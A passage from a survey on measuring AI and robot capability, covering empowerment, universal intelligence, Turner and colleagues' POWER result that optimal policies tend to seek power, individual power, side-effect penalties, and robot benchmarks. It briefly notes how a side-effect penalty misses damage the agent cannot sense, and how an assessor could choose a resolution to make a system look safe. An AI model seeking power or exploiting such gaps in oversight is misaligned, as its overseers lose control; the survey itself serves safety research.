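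This violates the requirement that no impactful act should score as trivial. Takahashi and Hayashi propose reporting how much empowerment a system can achieve for each amount of energy it uses, but this doesn't fix the problem because flipping either switch takes about the same energy.

For machines that take many commands, this limit is as uninformative as the one on bits of optimisation. A robot arm and a machine that dismantles stars would have the same limit if they took commands at the same rate for the same length of time.

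Empowerment's inventors proposed it as a guide to which situations an agent should seek, and for that purpose the number of options may well matter more than their size. The lamp and dam examples are a problem only when empowerment is used to measure how much an agent can change the world. Ji and colleagues also proved that an agent can have enormous empowerment but almost no influence over anything that affects its rewards.

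### How finely to divide the world

The score depends on which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand has a different result from turning it with the right. The results are the same if only the visible page matters, but different if the feeling in each hand matters too.

They solve this by counting an agent as having control over something only if its own sensors can later detect the effect, so nobody outside has to say which differences matter. They accept that an animal that can produce a flash in the dark and see it gets credit for the flash, whether or not it is useful.

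Because empowerment counts only effects that the agent can sense, it can miss effects that matter to an assessor. Salge and colleagues describe an agent in a grid with a box that it can push but can't detect. Its empowerment is the same everywhere, as if the box didn't exist. Similarly, if a machine could release a pathogen but couldn't detect the resulting illness, its ability to cause an epidemic would add nothing to its empowerment. A coarse sensor can also hide improvements. In one of the 2005 experiments, the agent's sensor had sixteen states, so its empowerment couldn't exceed 4 bits. When the experimenters let the agent make longer jumps, it reached 4 bits at all six positions they tried, so further improvements in its movement couldn't have raised its empowerment there.

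The assessor could use external instruments instead, but then has to choose their resolution. With perfect precision and no noise, the score is infinite, because a single exact position can encode unlimited information. Rounding to fixed intervals avoids this but creates false differences between positions. Suppose an agent can move 0.2 units in either direction along a line, and the assessor rounds positions to whole numbers. The agent seems to have two possible results at 1.5 but only one at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere.

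Real machines have some noise, so their scores are finite. *C-STEP* shows that when the noise is small, changing its size shifts every state's score by the same amount, so the ranking of states stays the same. The exact size of the noise therefore matters little when steering one machine, but it can change which of two machines scores higher. Suppose one machine can set a single slider anywhere along 1,024 millimetres, and another can set three sliders along 8 millimetres each. To the nearest millimetre, the first scores 10 bits and the second 9. To the nearest half-millimetre, the first scores 11 and the second 12, because the finer resolution adds a bit for every slider.

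### How far ahead to look

The length of the horizon matters just as much. One of the earliest examples was a maze of ten by ten cells, in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. With a horizon of one step, only adjacent walls affect the score, so a tiny room can score as high as an open field. With five steps, scores range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable cells. With a hundred steps, the agent can reach every cell from anywhere, so every position scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything sees no difference between situations.

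The horizon can also change which states score highest. Ji and colleagues tested an agent in two rooms joined by a door. When the agent looked about one step ahead, the doorway and the middle of each room all scored high. At about nineteen steps, the doorway stood out because the agent could quickly reach either room from there.

A short horizon would miss most of the damage from a forest fire, which takes hours to spread. A long horizon hides differences in speed, because a machine that needs a month to reach a result gets as much credit as one that needs a minute. Empowerment is also hard to compute over long horizons. With five possible actions per step, a hundred steps allow about 8 × 10⁶⁹ sequences, so researchers must use approximations.

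Empowerment can be measured from the final state alone or from everything that happens on the way. If someone can flip the lamp's switch once a second for a minute, the lamp's final state gives 1 bit, while a recording of the whole minute gives 60. A lamp with a camera pointed at it can therefore score much higher than a dam.

Defenders of empowerment generally accept that somebody has to make these choices. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) has the user select which parts of the state count and adds noise to keep the score finite. Salge and colleagues call the right level of power and resolution an open research question. Takahashi and Hayashi give the most practical answer, which is to report the resolution, noise and horizon with every score and hold them fixed across the systems being compared. They acknowledge that the resulting scores are relative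 to a benchmark rather than universal.

The ranking depends on the conventions chosen, as the sliders show, even though fixing them makes a comparison fair in the sense that every system faces the same rules. An assessor who wants to reassure the public could choose a resolution at which a worrying system scores low. Publishing scores at several resolutions and horizons would make such a choice harder to hide.

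## How many goals an agent could attain

One common philosophical account defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because they can spend it on almost anything they want, and a person tied to a chair has little power because they can't achieve most goals. Measures based on this idea need a set of possible goals, called a goal family, over which to add up or average an agent's success.

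This measure closely fits the definition of capability, because the assessor asks how well a system would do at each goal if it pursued that goal. The system's own goals don't matter as long as every system is assessed on the same family of goals. The measure can also reflect skill, whereas a robot arm's empowerment is the same with a good controller as with a bad one. But someone has to decide which goals to include and how much weight to give each.

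### Every environment a computer could simulate

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter chose the broadest family of environments in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the player should always guess one, which is right half the time, but a good player notices if the coins are biased and changes the guess. Each environment determines what earns a reward, so a family of environments is also a family of goals.

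Their family contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward can't exceed 1. An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V,

where V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because the family is infinite. They based these on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

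The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores lower than one that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and agents that remember more or plan further ahead score higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every environment consistent with its experience and always picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores lower than the agent with the table because it can only play chess.

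A score near zero is reasonable for Deep Blue's intelligence, but a measure of physical-world capability shouldn't score specialists this way, because a machine that could only design and release pathogens would also score close to zero. Most of the environments in the family also have nothing to do with the physical world. The family includes worlds with any computable laws of physics, and it gives more weight to tiny abstract games than to environments that take longer to describe, such as a watchmaker's workshop.

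Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on randomly generated environments instead. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but warned that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

### Average value over random rewards

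A narrower approach keeps one world fixed and varies only what the agent wants in it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used it to prove that, in many simple worlds, most goals make it worthwhile to keep options open. They assign a random reward to every state of the world and calculate how well an agent could do on average:

POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (V* − R).

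Here R is the reward for the agent's current state, and V* is the most reward it could collect from there on, including R. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues subtract R because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end receives the same reward forever, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there gets the better of two random rewards, so its POWER is 2/3. If it can visit the second state but has to come straight back, its POWER falls to 0.61 when γ = 0.5.

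An agent that can move directly to any of k states and stay there has a POWER of k/(k + 1). A machine that can put a ball at any of 1,024 heights scores 0.999, and no machine can score above 1, so the watchmaking arm and the star-dismantler can score at most about 0.001 higher. An assessor could spread the scores out by reporting −log₂(1 − POWER), which equals log₂(k + 1) and gives the ball about 10 bits and the watch about 525. But this conversion works only for rewards drawn uniformly, and it gives the same kind of count as empowerment.

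In its basic form, POWER also assumes that the agent always acts optimally. It measures how good a position is for such an agent, so it can't show what a particular AI model would do in that position. Turner and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix.

### Individual power and its axioms

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure called individual power that does depend on the agent's skill. They want AI systems to protect the power of the people around them, which requires measuring how much power a person has. They derive the measure from axioms, as mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel did for optimisation.

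A goal here is a set of states of the world, and it is attained when the world is in one of them. For each goal, C is the discounted chance that the person attains it. C is 1 if the goal is already attained. Otherwise it is the discount factor times the expected value of C one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that someone is sure to attain in exactly three steps has a C of 0.73. If the attempt works half the time, C is 0.36. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest of the formulas that their conditions on C allow.

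The next step is to combine the values of C into one score. Heitzig and Potham require the score to be neutral between goals, so that it depends only on the list of values and not on which goal has which value. Raising any value must raise the score, without sudden jumps. When two situations give the same chance of attaining some goal, that shared chance must not affect which situation ranks higher. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, a score with these properties must apply some function f to each C, add up the results, and apply an increasing function F to the total.

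Unreachable goals must add nothing to the score, so f(0) = 0. Otherwise, an assessor could change the score by adding impossible goals to the list.

The score must give extra weight to goals an agent can attain reliably. If an agent has a 60% chance of attaining one goal and a 40% chance of attaining another, moving ten percentage points from the second goal to the first must raise the score. The graph of f must therefore curve upwards.

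Delaying everything equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher. This rules out every curve except a power of C. For example, f = 2^C − 1 also curves upwards, but it fails this test. It scores one certain goal at 1 and two goals at 55% at 0.93, so the certain goal ranks higher. Halving all the chances reverses the order, because one goal at 50% scores 0.414 and two at 27.5% score 0.420. With f = C^ζ, where ζ is a fixed number above 1, halving every chance divides every total by the same factor, so the order can't change.

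Finally, independent situations must add. Someone who can put a ball in any of four trays and, separately, set a lamp to any of eight levels has 32 combined goals, and the score should be 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Because the chances of independent goals multiply, so do the totals, and only a logarithm turns products into sums. The result is

individual power = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all goals.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) used the same formula in an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, but called the choice of a logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". The additivity axiom gives a reason for that choice.

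The axioms don't determine ζ, but Heitzig and Potham argue for 2. A person who can choose any of k possible outcomes with certainty scores log₂ k. If pure chance picks the outcome, each goal has a chance of 1/k whatever the person does. They think the score should then be −log₂ k by symmetry, which requires ζ = 2.

With ζ = 2, someone who can attain any of four goals with certainty scores log₂(4 × 1²), or 2 bits. Someone who can attain any of four goals with 50% probability scores log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits, the same as someone with one certain outcome and no choice. (These figures leave out discounting and any goal that is already attained.) The second person would score −1 bit with ζ = 3 and almost 1 bit with ζ very close to 1.

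The symmetry argument wouldn't reassure a risk assessor, because a system that could attain any of a million goals, each with a chance of one in a thousand, also scores 0 bits. If many of those goals are catastrophes, that chance is far too high to ignore. The score is also very sensitive to the deadline. If the system has time for a thousand independent tries at its goal, the chance of success rises to 63% and the score to 18.6 bits, again without discounting.

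### From people to machines

Most of Heitzig and Potham's work is about combining scores across people and over time, with special protection for those who have the least power. An assessor rating a single machine doesn't need this part. They can use C and individual power unchanged if they can predict what the machine would do when pursuing each goal. For people, this prediction comes from a model of human behaviour. For an AI system that follows instructions, the assessor can tell it to pursue a goal and observe what it does, which tests fairly directly what it could do if it tried.

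Because the model of human behaviour allows for mistakes, more options can reduce individual power. Suppose a person is nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With eight options, they pick correctly 56% of the time and score 1.3 bits, the highest score they can get. With a hundred options, they pick correctly only 8% of the time and score −0.5 bits. It seems right for a machine with a confused controller to lose power in the same way, since a long list of possible actions is of little use to a system that can't find the one it needs.

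Some parts of the measure are harder to apply to AI systems. Individual power counts a goal as attained whatever means the person uses, including paying others, so an assessor who wanted to measure only the direct physical route would have to exclude such plans. Statistics and language models contain a great deal of information about what people want, which helps define the range of human goals. Nothing comparable limits an AI system's goal family, because the system could receive any instruction. Heitzig and Potham also leave their methods for estimating the score in large environments to a future follow-up.

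### Limiting side effects with the same idea

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner also helped to develop, uses goal attainment to keep an AI system from doing unintended damage. The designer gives the agent its task plus some auxiliary goals that it isn't meant to pursue. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could attain each auxiliary goal after taking the action and after doing nothing instead. It receives a penalty for any difference between the two estimates. Suppose the estimate for one auxiliary goal is 0.6 after doing nothing. Breaking its own arm might lower this to 0.2, for a penalty of 0.4, and taking control of the building might raise it to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.3.

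The choice of auxiliary goals seems to matter less here than one might expect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) ran its experiments in SafeLife, a game in which small disturbances can spread chaotically. It used a single auxiliary goal, generated automatically by a network that had learned during random exploration to compress the agent's observations into one number.

This is encouraging for safety, but it doesn't show that one arbitrary goal is enough to measure capability. A penalty only has to detect that something important has changed, while a capability score has to reflect how much a system could do, including in areas the auxiliary goal ignores. The method also has gaps as a penalty, because an agent whose auxiliary goals all concern its own sensor readings could do great damage where its sensors can't detect it, without being penalized.

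### The answer depends on which goals count

The main objection to all these measures is that the assessor can change the ranking by changing the goal family or its weights. For universal intelligence, the weights depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the assessor measures program lengths. Switching to another machine changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, and so each weight by at most a fixed factor. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines could still change which of two agents scores higher.

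Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of weights can almost entirely determine an agent's score. They give 99.9% of the total weight to an environment where one particular first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other leads to the maximum reward forever. Every agent that takes the fatal action scores at most 0.001, and every agent that avoids it scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards. If the fatal action is the one that AIXI, the theoretically perfect agent, would take, AIXI scores near the bottom. They also proved that any behaviour a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine.

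Legg and Hutter anticipated this objection and insisted on a simple reference machine. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but admitted that no elegant solution was known. Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short translation programs to and from a trusted one, but somebody has to choose the trusted machine. The limit on the length of these programs would also have to be strict, because cutting every ordinary environment to a thousandth of its usual weight, as in the example above, is equivalent to adding only about ten bits to its program.

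An honest assessor wouldn't pick a rigged machine by accident, so the result is less alarming in practice than it sounds, but it does mean that simplicity can't be the whole justification for the weights. Some decision theorists reject that justification entirely. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

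POWER has the same weakness. If the only rewarded state is the dead end, then the dead end has the highest POWER possible. To address this, Turner and colleagues take any way of assigning rewards, shuffle which states receive which rewards in every possible order, and count how often each of two states has more POWER than the other. If one state offers everything that the other does plus something extra, up to a relabelling of states, it has more POWER at least as often as the other does. This works well for comparing a dead end with a crossroads, because the result doesn't depend on the original choice of rewards.

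The vote counts every shuffled version equally, but Turner and colleagues point out that some may be much more likely in practice than others. Relabelling also takes no account of what the states are, so the lamp switch and the floodgate switch tie in the vote.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list of goals can distort the score for individual power, for example if it includes many variations of one goal and only one of another. They suggest making each possible state a goal, so that no separate list is needed. But in a footnote to the 2025 version, they had warned that single-state goals work badly when the model of the world becomes more detailed.

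In the forest fire example, with the two goals "stands" and "burns" and the usual one in fifty chance that the forest burns anyway, the arsonist scores log₂(0.98² + 1²), or 0.97 bits. If we instead describe the burnt forest as a thousand equally likely patterns of surviving trees, the arsonist can attain each pattern with a chance of only 0.1%. The squares of those thousand chances add only 0.001 to the sum inside the logarithm, so the score falls to −0.06 bits, even though the arsonist is exactly as dangerous as before.

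### The test cases under two goal families

We can see how much the ranking depends on the choice of goal family by comparing four hypothetical machines, each able to perform one of the test acts. We score them by individual power, with ζ = 2 and no discounting, under two families that both seem reasonable.

The arrangement family has one goal for each distinguishable arrangement of whatever the machine handles. The machines can choose among the same wide range of results as in the empowerment scores, except that each of the arsonist's fifteen starting points now leads at random to one of a thousand patterns.

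The goals in the size family don't depend on how matter is arranged. One goal is to leave everything alone, and the others are to move or transform at least 1 gram of matter, 10 grams, 100 grams, and so on. The ball weighs 100 grams and the watch parts weigh about 20. The fire consumes 20 million kilograms, and the star has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms.

| Test case | Arrangement family | Rank | Size family | Rank |
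|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the ball | 10 bits | 3 | 2.0 bits | 3 |
| Assembling the watch | 525 bits | 2 | 1.6 bits | 4 |
| Setting the forest alight | about 0 bits | 4 | 3.6 bits | 2 |
| Taking the star apart | 1,000 bits | 1 | 5.1 bits | 1 |

The watch drops from second place to last, and the fire rises from last to second. Neither family refers to the machines' goals, so both pass the goal-swap test. But both conflict with common sense, because the arrangement family ranks burning down a forest below lifting a ball, and the size family ranks making a watch below lifting a ball.

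Merging the two families only reproduces the arrangement family's ranking, because neutrality gives every goal the same weight and the arrangement family has vastly more goals. The ball still scores 10 bits and the fire 3.6.

Giving the size goals more weight can produce the order most people would probably choose, with the star highest, then the fire, the watch and the ball. To do so, each size goal has to weigh between about 1 × 10¹⁵⁷ and 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ times as much as an arrangement goal. Nobody would choose a weight in that range without already knowing the order they wanted. At 5 × 10¹⁵⁷, the measure barely separates the ball, the watch and the fire, which all score between 525 and 528 bits.

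A survey of which outcomes people consider important might give less extreme weights. Heitzig and Potham mention a related option for human power, replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely each goal is. For an AI system, an assessor could weight goals by the harm or benefit to people, which would rank the floodgates above the lamp. The system's own goals would still play no part in the score. But the weights would violate neutrality between goals, the axiom from which Heitzig and Potham's derivation starts. Two assessors who disagreed about what matters would also get different rankings of the same machines.

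## Tests on physical tasks

People who build robot benchmarks also need a list of goals, but they choose a set of physical tasks instead of deriving the list from axioms. They tell a system to do the tasks and count how often it succeeds. On this view, a system's capability is what it demonstrably does on those tasks, and an assessor doesn't need a general formula.

A robot that plugs in a charger during a test demonstrates that ability directly, and a sceptic can watch the video. The assessor doesn't have to estimate how likely the charger was to end up plugged in without the robot, or decide how finely to divide the plug's possible positions. A physical test also includes glare, slippery surfaces and worn gears, which a formula leaves out unless someone adds them.

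Written questions are a poor substitute for tests on physical tasks. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as text and with the model controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one, Claude Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so that rate doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a home. The study measured safety rather than skill, but a model that can't tell what is around it will also fail at ordinary tasks, even if it can describe them well.

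### Eighteen tasks on real robots

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is one of the more careful tests. It evaluates policies, programs that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The real-robot part has 18 tasks, six on each of three two-armed robots. The tasks include hanging up mugs, packing a backpack, taking Lego apart and plugging in a charger.

Human operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task for the policies to learn from. Each policy made ten attempts at every task, or 180 in total. Before each attempt, an evaluator laid a transparent picture of the planned layout over the live camera view and moved the objects until the two matched. Three evaluators scored the recordings independently under a double-blind protocol. They noted full successes and gave partial credit for completed steps.

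The best of the ten policies, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts. Its success rate was 22% on one robot and 3% on another. A policy called DM0 failed all 180 of its attempts, and no policy succeeded in plugging in the charger.

Human experts who operated the same robots by remote control succeeded every time. This comparison is more useful than one with a person working by hand, because the experts and the policies use the same body. It shows that the arms are good enough for these tasks and that the failures come from the policies. Empowerment couldn't have shown this, because it depends on the available commands.

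RoboDojo also has 42 simulated tasks, and most policies made 150 attempts at each. The best policy, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, had an average success rate of 8.8% across five kinds of skill, while human experts reached 76%. The experts did worst on tasks that need precision, with 64%. They worked through a virtual-reality headset, which may have made it harder to judge when two objects were touching, so their score may partly reflect the simulator's limits.

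Chen and colleagues varied the lighting, background, clutter and objects in twelve of the simulated tasks. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score, which includes partial credit, fell from 22 out of 100 to 1.6. Another policy, Spatial Forcing, fell from 21 to 7. Two policies that scored almost the same in familiar scenes therefore differed by more than a factor of four in unfamiliar ones.

RoboDojo also has some protection against gaming. Developers can see the main test layouts, so the organisers run each submission on hidden layouts as well. Commercial companies have no part in running the official evaluation.

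### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models can control a robot by writing code for it, and some now do so better than programs built specially for robots. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a firm that offers evaluations of robot models, reports that language models hold the top two places in the firm's ranking of robot controllers, led by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Playground has also tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of their tasks that the best controller completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to late November 2026.

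On the hardest real-robot tasks in a benchmark called RoboDojo-RC, the best language model succeeds 10% of the time, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of model use. Playground projects that the success rate will rise within a year to about 90% if the pace of improvement since September continues, or to about 25% at the slower pace of the past two years. The faster projection is based on only three months of progress, and the gap between the two suggests how uncertain they are.

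Language models and specialised policies also have different strengths. According to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99% on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. The four language models tested beat the specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialised policy, Paimon, at jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

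RoboColiseum also found that a little help made a large difference. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly and couldn't lift it until somebody told it to hold the handles. In another experiment, when the testers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, the model's success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the average time rose from 33 to 58 minutes. A model might score higher with help that a test doesn't provide, which is one reason to treat test scores as lower bounds.

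A test can also help a system by letting it practise. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controls a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. It gets five practice attempts at each task and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. The testers then score it on ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. This seems closer to measuring what a system could do if it tried, since a capable agent would normally practise an unfamiliar job first.

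### Choosing the tasks

On 28 November 2026, the organisers of the Robots' Last Exam test published its first ten scenes from real jobs, including making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored zero on manipulation, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). Five days earlier, Playground had ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first among robot controllers. The two results are compatible because a success rate depends on how difficult the tasks are as well as on the system's ability.

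The choice of tasks can also decide which system wins. *ManipScope* (2026) gives success rates for twelve policies over 100 attempts at each task. Two of them, G0.5 and WLA, have very different strengths:

| Task | G0.5 | WLA |
|---|---|---|
| Grabbing a dumbbell | 90% | 47% |
| Placing a tea box on a stand | 67% | 22% |
| Grasping an unfamiliar mallet | 79% | 95% |
| Lifting a trophy | 30% | 76% |

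A test of only the first two tasks would put G0.5 far ahead, averaging 78.5% against 34.5%. A test of only the last two would put WLA ahead, averaging 85.5% against 54.5%. Either test would look like a reasonable sample of picking things up and putting them down. Goal families have the same problem, but it is easier to see here because each item is an ordinary task and any reader can argue about whether it belongs.

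The number of attempts also affects how precisely a test measures a policy's success rate. If a policy succeeds once in ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40% (95% interval). If it succeeds in 16 of 100 attempts, the range is 10% to 24%. Real robots are slow and somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt, so testers must choose between testing many tasks roughly and testing a few precisely. RoboDojo's ten attempts are enough to compare policies overall across 18 tasks, but not to compare two policies on a single task.

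A tester also has to decide how much credit to give an incomplete attempt. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, reports both a success rate and a progress score, which measures how many of a task's steps a policy completes. A policy called DreamZero completed fewer than 5% of its tasks but had a progress score of 34. Policies almost never finished plugging in a charger or driving a screw, though they often got partway. A buyer needs the success rate, because a nearly inserted screw is of no use. An assessor watching for dangerous new skills would want the progress score as well, because it can rise long before the first success.

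### The OECD's levels

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises mostly rich countries on economic policy, rates AI on five-level scales rather than in percentages. Level 1 covers problems that engineers solved long ago, and AI at level 5 can do everything people can do in the area the scale covers. Two of the nine scales concern physical action. The manipulation scale covers handling objects, and the robotic intelligence scale covers combining movement, perception and planning to act independently. Typical tasks show roughly what the levels mean.

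| Level | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving cereal boxes from fixed positions into cases | Repeating one simple job in a fully known setting |
| 2 | Putting toy blocks from a table into a container | Picking fruit |
| 3 | Setting a table | Helping to assemble furniture |
| 4 | Unloading a dishwasher | Cooking with whatever ingredients are available |
| 5 | Helping a person to dress | Helping people with disabilities at home |

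Experts place AI on a scale by combining formal tests, competition results and studies of individual systems, and they use judgement where evidence is missing. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers then reviewed them. Experts have to rely heavily on judgement when they rate robots. The researcher who developed the manipulation scale found 11 suitable benchmark tasks for the lower levels, but no benchmark that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively.

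The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts both manipulation and robotic intelligence at level 2. Its typical examples are a robot arm in a tightly controlled factory and an autonomous delivery robot. These ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024, well over a year before any of the results above.

The levels describe what improvement would look like before anyone has built a test for it, and a policymaker will understand "can unload a dishwasher" more easily than a score of 22.9. But five levels are too few to track a series of similar systems, and the scale stops at human ability. A machine that could handle objects a thousand times smaller than any a person can handle would still be at level 5. The OECD says it may add superhuman levels later.

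The rule for reaching a level can also hide a system's one strong skill. AI must consistently and reliably have most aspects of the ability that a level describes, or all of them in the stricter version in the chapter on methods. A system with one level 5 skill and otherwise level 2 skills would therefore stay at level 2, even if the level 5 skill were the dangerous one.

The robotic intelligence scale has a more basic problem as a measure of capability. At level 5, a robot must be able to make ethical decisions and refuse tasks that conflict with legal or moral guidelines. A robot that lost its scruples but kept all its skills would no longer qualify. This requirement may suit a scale of how well AI can fill human roles, but it makes the scale fail the goal-swap test and give a lower rating to the robot that should worry a risk assessor more.

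### Comparing robots with human workers

Another way to choose tasks is to take them from the labour market. In the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Scores on a realistic test can therefore rise quickly, but this index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer.

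The closest counterpart we found for physical labour is Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026). It estimates that, in American jobs, existing machines can do about three-quarters of physical tasks, which take up 34% of all working hours. Driving and warehouse jobs score high, while nursing and general repair score low. The paper did not test robots on these jobs, so it isn't really a physical version of the Remote Labor Index. Robots' Last Exam, with its tea shop and coffee bar, is closer in that respect.

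Robots can do an estimated three-quarters of physical tasks, yet the best policy in RoboDojo succeeded only one time in eight. Much of the gap comes from the setting. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news article, reports that the researchers counted a task even if robots can do it only in a place designed for them, such as an assembly line. They recorded separately whether robots could also manage in tidy places such as warehouses, or in unpredictable ones such as roads. The estimate also covers all available robots together, so a welding machine and a self-driving taxi both add to the total, whereas RoboDojo tests whether one policy can learn many tasks. A high estimate for all robots therefore doesn't show that any single machine can do much physical work, which is what an assessor of one AI system needs to know.

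Anthropic also found that robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. Like replacement price, this share depends on the labor market as well as on what robots can do, so it would rise if wages doubled, even if no robot improved.

The two approaches give very different impressions of progress. Playground calculates that since September the best controller's odds of outscoring an older policy have doubled about every five weeks. Anthropic estimates that each year robots become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, halving the remaining work would take about 34 years. Part of the difference is that Anthropic's figure is an average over decades, while Playground's covers three months. Beating an older policy is also much easier than learning to do an additional job reliably.

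### Measuring tasks by human time

For software, METR and others rate AI models by how long the tasks they can do would take a skilled person. METR's "time horizon" is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This measure is useful because one familiar unit covers tasks that take anywhere from seconds to months.

RoboDojo reports success rates, but its demonstrations give a rough idea of how long the tasks take a person. Operators recorded 1,800 demonstrations of the real tasks, totaling 17.9 hours, so a person took about 36 seconds per task on average, even when working through a robot arm. The best policy in July failed seven out of eight attempts at tasks of about this length.

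However, a time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are usually harder for the machine. This seems much less true of physical work than of programming. Self-driving cars can already complete an hour-long taxi journey, but all ten of RoboDojo's policies failed every time at plugging in a charger, which takes a person seconds. A single time horizon for robots would therefore depend mostly on whether the tester included more tasks like driving or more like plugging in a charger.

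Time can still be useful for comparing people and machines on one job. In August 2025, Anthropic asked teams of employees who weren't robotics experts to get a robot dog to do various tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, couldn't get past the preliminary step of connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 did every task the teams had completed, without human help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team. The people were also working through the robot, so the comparison shows how quickly a model can take control of unfamiliar equipment, not that a robot dog does 20 times as much physical work as a person.

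### From the laboratory to a workplace

A robot may pass every test in a laboratory and still be useless at a real site. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* gives the example of a hospital delivery robot that drives well along a corridor but may still fail because the lifts are full, the staff have changed their routine or the hospital's software won't accept its messages. Test results may also understate how much people are helping. A robot can have few recorded collisions because a trained engineer keeps restarting it, and the next site may not have such an engineer.

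Ando, who works at Panasonic, proposes measuring readiness as well as task success. He would report separate scores in four groups. The first covers competence at the task, and the second covers technical matters such as setup time, reliability and energy use. The third covers demands on staff and the organisation, including how often people have to step in. The last covers safety, security, governance and whether the robot still works properly after an update.

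Some of these scores act as gates, meaning that a robot must reach a minimum on each one, however well it does on the others. If the minimum for security is 0.7, a robot that scores 0.4 on security and 0.95 on three other measures isn't ready, even though its average is 0.81. Ando treats safety, security, governance and updates as gates, as well as the robot's ability to notice when it has left the conditions it can handle. He calls these conditions the site envelope, and they include the layout of the building, the way people work there and the limits of what the model can recognise. A robot that detects it is outside the envelope should restrict what it does, hand over to a person or stop safely.

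His most practical suggestion is to publish a short card with every result. It would list the robot, the site, the number of attempts, the setup effort and every human intervention, and mark anything the researchers didn't test as "not measured". This would take little effort. He also describes how to check whether the scores are meaningful. If robots that score well at the start of a trial don't later need fewer interventions or fail less often, researchers should change the scores. The scheme is still a proposal and needs this kind of evidence before anyone relies on its numbers.

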